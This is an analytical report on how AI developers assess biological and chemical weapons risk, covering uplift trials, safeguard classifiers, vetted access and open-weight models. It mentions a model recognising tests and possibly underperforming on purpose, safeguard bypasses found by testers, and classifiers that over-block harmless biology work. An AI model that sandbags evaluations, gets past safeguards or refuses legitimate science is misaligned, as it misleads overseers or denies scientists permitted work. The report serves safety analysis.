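Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with more people and a newer model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the November system card. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 of 16 in one about rare earths, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. With eight-hour working days, that estimate implies the teams worked more than seven times as fast as they could have alone. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model mostly helped teams produce plans that graders did not expect to work.

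### Evidence on chemical weapons

The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI cover both biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic has much less evidence about chemical weapons. All five automated tests for Mythos 5.1 concern biology. The model did well on a benchmark of ordinary organic chemistry, which does not test whether it can help make a weapon.

Anthropic depends on very small expert panels. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons tested Mythos Preview in April, and both found it good at combining published knowledge but weak at anything new. Of the three experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two thought it was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

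The three experts' ratings span most of the scale. The third expert may have set a harder problem or been less skilled at using the model, or the other two may have been too generous. With only three experts, Anthropic cannot tell which explanation is right. Given what the OPCW's experts found about synthesis-planning tools, the lack of evidence from developers is not a reason to think the risk is small.

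### Uplift trials and their numbers

A controlled uplift trial compares people with and without access to a model. In 2025 Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days writing a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). That July the institute found no comparable trial by any of six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek.

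Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, while people with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The uplift ratio, which is the first score divided by the second, was about 2.5. Anthropic has since released several much stronger models.

Readers need the underlying scores to interpret the ratio. An improvement from 2 to 5 per cent also gives a ratio of 2.5, although both plans would be nearly useless. If the group without the model scored 50 per cent, the ratio could not exceed 2, however good the model was. A stronger control group can therefore make a model look less dangerous.

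Small groups also make the ratio uncertain. Suppose each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With averages of 63 and 25 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 4.3. A developer could not tell from this result whether a model had exceeded a limit of, say, 3.

In April 2026 Anthropic ran a trial in which participants wrote a laboratory protocol for a virus that is hard to work with but already described in published research. The online summary of the system card gives an average of 27 per cent for the control group and 68 per cent for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The ratio is again about 2.5, but it appears to compare people with a model working alone rather than measure how much the model helps people.

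Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. These counts are more revealing than grades, because graders can give partial credit for a protocol that is mostly right, but one critical failure may be enough to ruin the work in a laboratory. In a related trial, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts produced plans without such shortcomings fairly consistently, which led Anthropic to describe the model as multiplying abilities that people already have.

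A novice with a good protocol must still be able to carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind used in virology. About 5.2 per cent of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. People with models did better on four of five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may instead have hindered people.

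This trial is the best reason to doubt that a high score on a written plan predicts success in a laboratory. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not show that giving novices AI is harmless. It also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at spotting a novice's mistakes.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argued from examples of the explanations models would give that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. These examples are good evidence that the knowledge is available, but weaker evidence about whether people could carry out the work. Brent and McKelvey also wanted better benchmarks built around the tasks a person would have to complete, which would help show whether people could do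 so.

### Whether tests find a model's full ability

A test can underestimate a model that has too little time or computing power. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the RNA test. Human participants had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The critics price those tokens at about $50 and estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They want Anthropic to show how scores change as the model gets more computing power.

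Anthropic ran a version of the test with 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But Anthropic also gave the model graded reports from eight earlier attempts by another model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger budget. The critics' request for tests with larger budgets is reasonable, since a state laboratory could afford to spend far more than $50.

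Removing safeguards for testing can cause other problems. The version of Mythos 5.1 that the red teamers used still occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did them badly, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions. Anthropic also suspects that this version had worse scientific judgement than the released model, which it says modestly reduces its confidence. This second problem matters more because poor judgement was one of Anthropic's main reasons for deciding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

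Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2 during its alignment audits, which examine whether a model behaves well. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a real choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

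Those audits did not test biological knowledge, so the figures do not show that any model hid its abilities in a weapons test. A model that recognises a dangerous request might refuse it or give a deliberately poor answer, and either would make it look less capable. Developers can check for this by comparing versions with and without safety training, as Anthropic does, but the comparison works only if the version without safety training answers as well as it can.

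### From scores to a decision

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1. It said it could not be fully confident that the model had, but the model was generally more capable than earlier ones it had treated that way. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported scientific findings and plans that ignored practical limits such as laboratory space. Even so, it gave the model wider biological safeguards than CB-1 required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports the same verdict and safeguards.

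Developers often add safeguards to a model because they cannot rule out that it is dangerous. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks when it could not rule out that a model had reached OpenAI's Critical level. This policy is sensible because extra safeguards mostly inconvenience legitimate scientists, while releasing a dangerous model without them could contribute to many deaths. But it makes a model's safeguards poor evidence of how dangerous the developer believes the model to be.

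Anthropic assumes that its recent models have crossed the CB-1 threshold unless it can show otherwise, but that they have not crossed the CB-2 threshold until there is stronger evidence that they have. The additional safeguards make the second assumption less risky, but they also mean that the formal CB-2 verdict has less effect on what users can do.

Critics mostly accept Anthropic's conclusions but object to how it reaches them. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but asks what score would have changed the answer and doubts that the current method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The LessWrong reviewers agree with the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but point out that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts.

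Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot specify in detail which future tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is partly because models keep becoming too capable for existing tests to measure, and a cutoff score chosen two years ago would probably be useless now. The company could still commit in advance to acting on a particular kind of finding, such as several specialists independently giving a model the top rating.

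*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Google DeepMind already sets alert levels below its thresholds to give itself time to respond. More levels would better describe Anthropic's recent decisions, since it has been adding safeguards between the two thresholds. The new levels would still need tests that are hard enough to measure what current models can do.

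Outsiders also struggle to check the judgement because much of the evidence is secret. Publishing the plans that experts wrote with a model could help someone make a weapon, and published test questions can end up in later models' training data. Outsiders helped Anthropic design tests, rate the model's assistance and grade the results, but the LessWrong reviewers found no sign that any of them had independently assessed its conclusion about chemical and biological risk. The research group METR had examined only the model's ability to automate AI research. The reviewers want an independent assessor to see the unpublished data, question the company and publish its own conclusions before each major release, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports.

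## How refusals, filters and access limits work

A developer that decides its model needs protection can put several checks between the model and its users. Most of them require a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which people use over the internet. Suppose a doctoral student asks such a model why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The question could come from a vaccine project or a weapons project. Before the student sees an answer, the developer can check the account, the model can refuse, and classifiers can block the exchange. Afterwards, the developer can review the account and, in a serious case, tell the authorities.

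### Account checks and trained refusal

The developer starts with what it knows about the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company can switch this model to a stricter setting that covers more dual-use questions when the risk seems high. A business that builds an app on the model can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. These checks barely affect ordinary users, but they work only if the developer already has a reason to be suspicious, and an account reveals little about the person behind it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that campaigns to copy the abilities of advanced models often use thousands of fake accounts.

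If the account raises no concern, the student's question reaches the model. OpenAI trains its models on real and invented conversations about dangerous organisms and risky laboratory work, so they learn to decline some requests and answer others without the dangerous details. This method needs almost no extra computing and no stored data. Its main drawback is that the model sometimes refuses requests from legitimate scientists.

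OpenAI tested the trained behaviour of GPT-6 Astra alone, with the other safeguards off. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, tested a version with safeguards on.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe responses to the most severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe responses to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
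| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

In both sets of results, the newer model stopped more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. SecureBio found a lower refusal rate with more safeguards running, but it decided for itself which requests a model should refuse, while OpenAI scored the model against OpenAI's own policy. SecureBio's test also counts any substantive answer as a failure, even though some answers are much less dangerous than others. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence that the model follows company policy, and SecureBio's suggest that an outside specialist would set a stricter policy.

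Some users try to get around refusals, so OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to get past earlier versions. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2 per cent of the severe biological prompts, compared with 10.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers had targeted older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes GPT-6 Astra's score more convincing.

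### Classifiers

Classifiers check the question, the answer or both. OpenAI trains them separately from the main model so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it is dangerous. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer for a separate check. OpenAI's list of restricted dual-use assistance includes help with a failed respiratory virus experiment, so the student would probably get no useful answer.

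With Anthropic's Fable models, by contrast, a less capable Opus model answers when a classifier detects a restricted request. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that users will always know when this happens. The student would get some help, but from the weaker model.

The most detailed public measurements of classifiers come from two Anthropic studies. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 ordinary conversations (about 19) and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a bypass as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

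| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| The same, with a first check that reuses the main model's own calculations | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

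The clearest result is the fall in the amount of computing needed. The last design sends only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second, more computationally demanding check. If the first design added roughly as much computing as the classifiers in the 2025 study, the last one would add less than 1 per cent.

There is weaker evidence that the last design is also harder to bypass. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious bypass, which did not produce detailed answers to all eight questions. With one success, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, a range that includes the first design's rate. The last design wrongly blocked 0.05 per cent of traffic, compared with 0.073 per cent for the first design. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, which makes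 the improvement look larger.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found ways past the safeguards in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to do this rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one from minutes to several hours. A requirement of several hours of expert work would stop most novices, but a state laboratory could easily supply it.

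Such tests can also make a model look easier to bypass than it is in practice. OpenAI told its outside testers which safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary users are not told, and four private organisations still found no bypass of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Companies can also repair weaknesses after release. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a bypass prompted American export controls on Fable 5 within weeks of its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic added a classifier that stops the bypass in over 99 per cent of cases.

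### How much biology a classifier blocks

The low false alarm rates in Anthropic's studies come from classifiers that look for a fairly narrow range of weapons content. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, which sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model, because it was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons topics was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups could present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

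Anthropic said that its restrictions left more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions unaffected, but a biologist might find nearly every session affected. The restrictions affected harmless work because so much of biology is dual use. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (pharmaphorum) describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained it. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent, mostly by letting through health and educational questions. Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company defends its broad first version by arguing that the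 alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. That argument is reasonable for a temporary measure, but it gets weaker the longer working biologists have to wait.

### Account review, privacy and reports

A classifier judges one exchange at a time. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's monitor for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, blocked 98.7 per cent of risky prompts in a simulation. At that rate about one risky prompt in 77 would get through, and the test did not account for people who reword a request and try again. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI is less worried about a single dangerous answer because its research indicates that making a weapon would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice a pattern.

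When an account sets off enough warnings, OpenAI's systems, and sometimes a person, examine it more deeply. The company can then watch the account more closely, restrict what the user can ask, invite them to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that this approach is imprecise, because valuable defensive research can set off the same warnings.

Account review reduces users' privacy more than the other safeguards do, because the company has to keep their conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic on its most capable models, including that of business customers. It promised to record every time an employee looked at the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

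Many businesses do not want a supplier to hold their data, and by September Anthropic had changed its policy. Under its new system, customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, where automated monitoring still runs, and by default the customer does any human review. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without data storage until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still lists 30-day storage as the default. The new system suits a bank that wants to catch one dishonest employee, but it is less suitable when the customer itself is the concern, as with the military institution in one of the cases Anthropic published this year.

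A company can ban a user but cannot search a laboratory or arrest anyone, so a serious case has to go to the police or an intelligence agency. The American state laws on AI safety require developers to report critical incidents, but an attempt that a classifier blocked would probably not count. Companies therefore have wide discretion over what they report about individual users. Reporting is harder when the user is in another country.

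### A million biology requests

Suppose a developer receives a million biology requests in a month, ten of them from one person who wants to build a weapon. Suppose also that its safeguards flag 80 per cent of dangerous requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones, rates close to SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra. The safeguards would flag eight of the ten dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer who opened a flagged request at random would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding a dangerous one.

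| False alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged | False flags for each correct one | Reviewing time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | About 6,250 | 4,200 hours |
| 1% | About 10,000 | About 1,250 | 830 hours |
| 0.05% | About 500 | About 60 | 42 hours |

At the highest rate, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to read one month's flags. The lowest rate matches the share of all traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifier blocked, but biology questions would trigger such a classifier more often than average, so the bottom row understates the workload. SecureBio's harmless questions may be harder to classify than everyday ones, in which case the top row overstates it.

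Reviewing accounts rather than individual requests makes the task much more manageable. Suppose the harmless requests come from 50,000 people who send 20 each, and reviewers open only accounts with at least five flags. They would almost certainly open the dangerous user's account. If false alarms happened at random, they would also open the accounts of only about 130 lawful users, and a small team could read all of those users' conversations within days.

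In practice, false alarms cluster among people whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. A virologist might trigger five flags in a morning, so the list would consist largely of professional biologists. Reviewers would then have to work out what each of them intended, often from messages that would look the same whether the intent was harmless or dangerous. Automatic blocking avoids this review, but the developer would turn away those 50,000 harmless requests to stop eight dangerous ones.

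### One model, two levels of access

A developer that knows which of its users are professional biologists can stop treating their normal work as suspicious. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs the same.

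Biologists apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members get safeguards designed for professional research, but the restrictions in other fields stay in place. If the student's university belonged to the programme, Mythos 5.2 could help with the failed experiment. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for life science organisations. It checks the institution and the intended use, monitors the account after approval, and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

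For most other work, the safeguards make little difference. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Nearly all the burden falls on people who work in the restricted fields but have not been able to get access. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations could use it. Anthropic had said in August, in *Expanding support for scientists*, that other biologists and chemists would have to keep using Opus models for now. Independent researchers and small foreign laboratories may find it hardest to prove their good faith, even if their work is harmless.

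With vetting, the developer judges the organisation instead of the request, much as export officials rely on who the buyer is. This should work well against novices, who have no institution to vouch for them. It is weaker against insiders. Investigators eventually linked the anthrax letters of 2001 to a US Army laboratory that would have passed almost any vetting. A state programme that presents itself as public health research might also pass, unless the developer or the US government knew more about it than its application revealed.

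### Where these safeguards do not reach

A government with its own models can decide which requests they refuse. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. If such a state's models are weaker than the leading American ones, safeguards on the American models may still slow its weapons programme, but only until its own developers catch up.

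Safeguards also do little once someone has stolen a model's weights, its trained parameters. The thief could run the model without account checks, classifiers or reviewers, because these operate outside the weights. Trained refusal would remain, but the thief could weaken it with further training, as users can with openly published models. OpenAI tries to prevent theft with access controls, limits on what can leave its networks, and a programme to detect disloyal staff. It also encrypts stored copies of GPT-6 Astra.

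A user who gets a refusal from one company's model can try another's. The UK government notes that protection still varies between companies, and it also varies between models from the same company. On the adversarial test where GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2 per cent of severe biological prompts, OpenAI's cheapest new model, GPT-6 Luna, refused 73 per cent. Strong safeguards on one model therefore achieve most while no less protected model can give the same help. Competitors can shorten that period through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic also tries to detect distillation, since a copy could have much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

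## Why safeguards weaken when model weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests, monitor users or ban them, just as if the weights had been stolen. It also cannot recall the model. Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for every user by adding a classifier, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but people can keep using the old one.

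People who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. It is harder for them to add knowledge the model never learned, so a developer that wants a lasting safeguard has to plan it before training starts.

The largest open-weight models are too big to run on an ordinary computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Many people will therefore use it through a cloud company, which could screen requests as a developer does. But a user who disliked the company's rules could look for another host or rent machines directly. These obstacles may slow a novice a little but would hardly affect a state laboratory.

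### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards on a closed model delay misuse until an open-weight model can give the same help. Estimates of that delay range from about three to eight months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry measured the lag in hacking ability separately in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the American government's testing group, used both public and secret tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result.

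| Estimate | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI average, September 2026 | Several | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months |
| Barry, cyber only | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |

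The choice of tests probably explains part of the spread. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions, at about 91 per cent each, but scored 42 per cent to Opus's 61 on a secret software test. The science questions include biology and chemistry, so the gap in scientific knowledge may be smaller than the gap in overall scores. But the leading models now answer nearly all of those questions correctly, so the test distinguishes poorly between them.

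None of these estimates measures weapons-relevant biology, but general scores allow a rough comparison. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the general score of Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as having crossed its lower threshold, CB-1. If the two models are also similar in biology, anyone can now download abilities that Anthropic thinks it must guard. General scores cannot show whether they are, and Kimi may be weaker in biology. Mozilla also notes that one index scored an earlier Fable model with its safeguards on, which could have lowered that model's score.

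### Tests of open-weight models

Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company imagined an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI then made a private copy of the model that did not refuse requests and was as capable in biology as its methods could make it.

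On one set of long questions about biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy outscored human experts. A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of what a determined user could get from a published model.

The altered copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. In four other tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only slightly to what open-weight models could already do. They had not given the rival models the same extra training, so the true difference may have been even smaller.

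Reflection AI, an American company, also compared its first open-weight model with what was already public. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons, meaning in part that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can download an equally capable one. But over many releases the same test would let the danger grow in small steps, which is why OpenAI's High threshold has a fixed baseline. OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against that threshold.

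Government tests of Chinese models have been narrower. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American models with their safeguards on. CAISI graded whether the answers were compliant and detailed, but did not check whether they were correct. The result is good evidence that the Chinese developer trained its model to be less cautious, but it does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

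In July 2026 British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026) says that Kimi K3's low cost, open weights and lack of guardrails alarmed national security officials. Its writer, who once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that publication of CAISI's assessments had been blocked.

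There is even less evidence about chemical weapons. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss did not reach its High threshold for biological or chemical risk, but the detailed tests in its worst-case study were about biology.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can remove documents on dangerous subjects from the text collections they use to train language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would leave a gap in a model's knowledge that users could not easily fill. They searched every document for terms common in writing about biological threats. If a document contained at least two, they used a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, to decide whether to remove it. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document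 containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main collection.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and tested them with harmless questions that overlap with weapons-relevant biology. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they did not get worse at unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

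Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments from training data, so that a mostly harmless document lost only its sensitive parts. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

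Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, contrary to the worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise requests it should refuse.

OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It roughly halved several sets of biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A large model can presumably learn most of a subject from half the material, so a developer may have to remove nearly all of it, which would also make the model less useful for vaccine work.

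Filtering training data cannot stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant passage. The model adds less then, because the user has already found the information, but it could still explain a paper that a novice would not understand.

Experts also disagree about how well filtering protects against someone willing to retrain the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The harmless dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000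 to create. A novice would struggle to assemble such data, while a state laboratory could use its own experts.

None of these experimental models was capable enough to give serious help with a weapon, so the studies don't show whether a much more capable model could work out missing facts from the rest of its scientific knowledge.

Some developers are still at an early stage of filtering training data. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data for personal information and explicit content, and plans filters tailored to particular harms for future models. Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. A developer could then delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users.

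### Biological design tools

With most biological design tools, a scientist enters a sequence without having to explain its purpose, so training the tool to refuse harmful requests would achieve little. Most of these tools are open-weight, and they are much smaller than the leading chatbots, which makes them easier to train, share and change.

Developers have mostly relied on leaving data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

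Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested such exclusions by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but improved almost as much for other proteins. On one measure in a mid-sized model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1 per cent of the data, had roughly 60 per cent of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives.

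These safety gains did not last, because further training on the missing viral proteins restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. Most of the relevant data is public. The effect was also uneven, with one family of viruses accounting for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss on the main measure. The tests measured general skill with viral proteins, which is only an indirect guide to whether a model could help design a weapon.

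Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They found some support for controlling data, because their models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on it and learned little about it from other families. Such controls would work best for new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

In September 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, and that some of the designs worked in the laboratory. According to *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), news of AI-designed viruses for fighting bacteria prompted more calls for an international agreement in August 2026. Lewis describes these as the first AI-designed viruses, but the Evo viruses had been reported almost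 a year earlier.

Viruses that infect bacteria do not infect people, and a simple one is probably much easier to design than a virus that spreads among people. So although the results are strong evidence that AI can design a working virus, they are only weak evidence that it can design a human pathogen. Genomes were excluded from Evo 2's training data to make dangerous viruses harder to design. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough, because other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on the excluded genomes.

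NTI proposes managed access, in which developers would let only verified users use the biological models that add to the risk. A developer could run such a model online and monitor its use, or give the weights to approved laboratories. Sharing the weights would suit scientists with confidential data, but the model would then be only as secure as the least careful laboratory. Managed access also requires developers to cooperate, because one group can undo another's restrictions by publishing a similar model.

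Technical safeguards have some support in China. After talks in Beijing in November 2025, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for technical guardrails on AI tools for biology. Their statement does not bind either government.

### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open-weight models argue that outsiders can examine them, find their weaknesses and make them safer. Some research on safeguards depends on such access. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them, and Maiwald and colleagues built on an openly documented protein model.

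Publishing model weights also makes AI cheaper and leaves users less dependent on a few companies. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava diseases on a phone without a signal. In August 2026 Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30 per cent of Fable 5's price. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to run such models, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security.

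China's government has begun to promote open-source AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged delegates to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. China's draft export rules would also let companies publish restricted technology under an automatic licence. But *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that the government support that has considerably helped China's open-weight developers may not continue.

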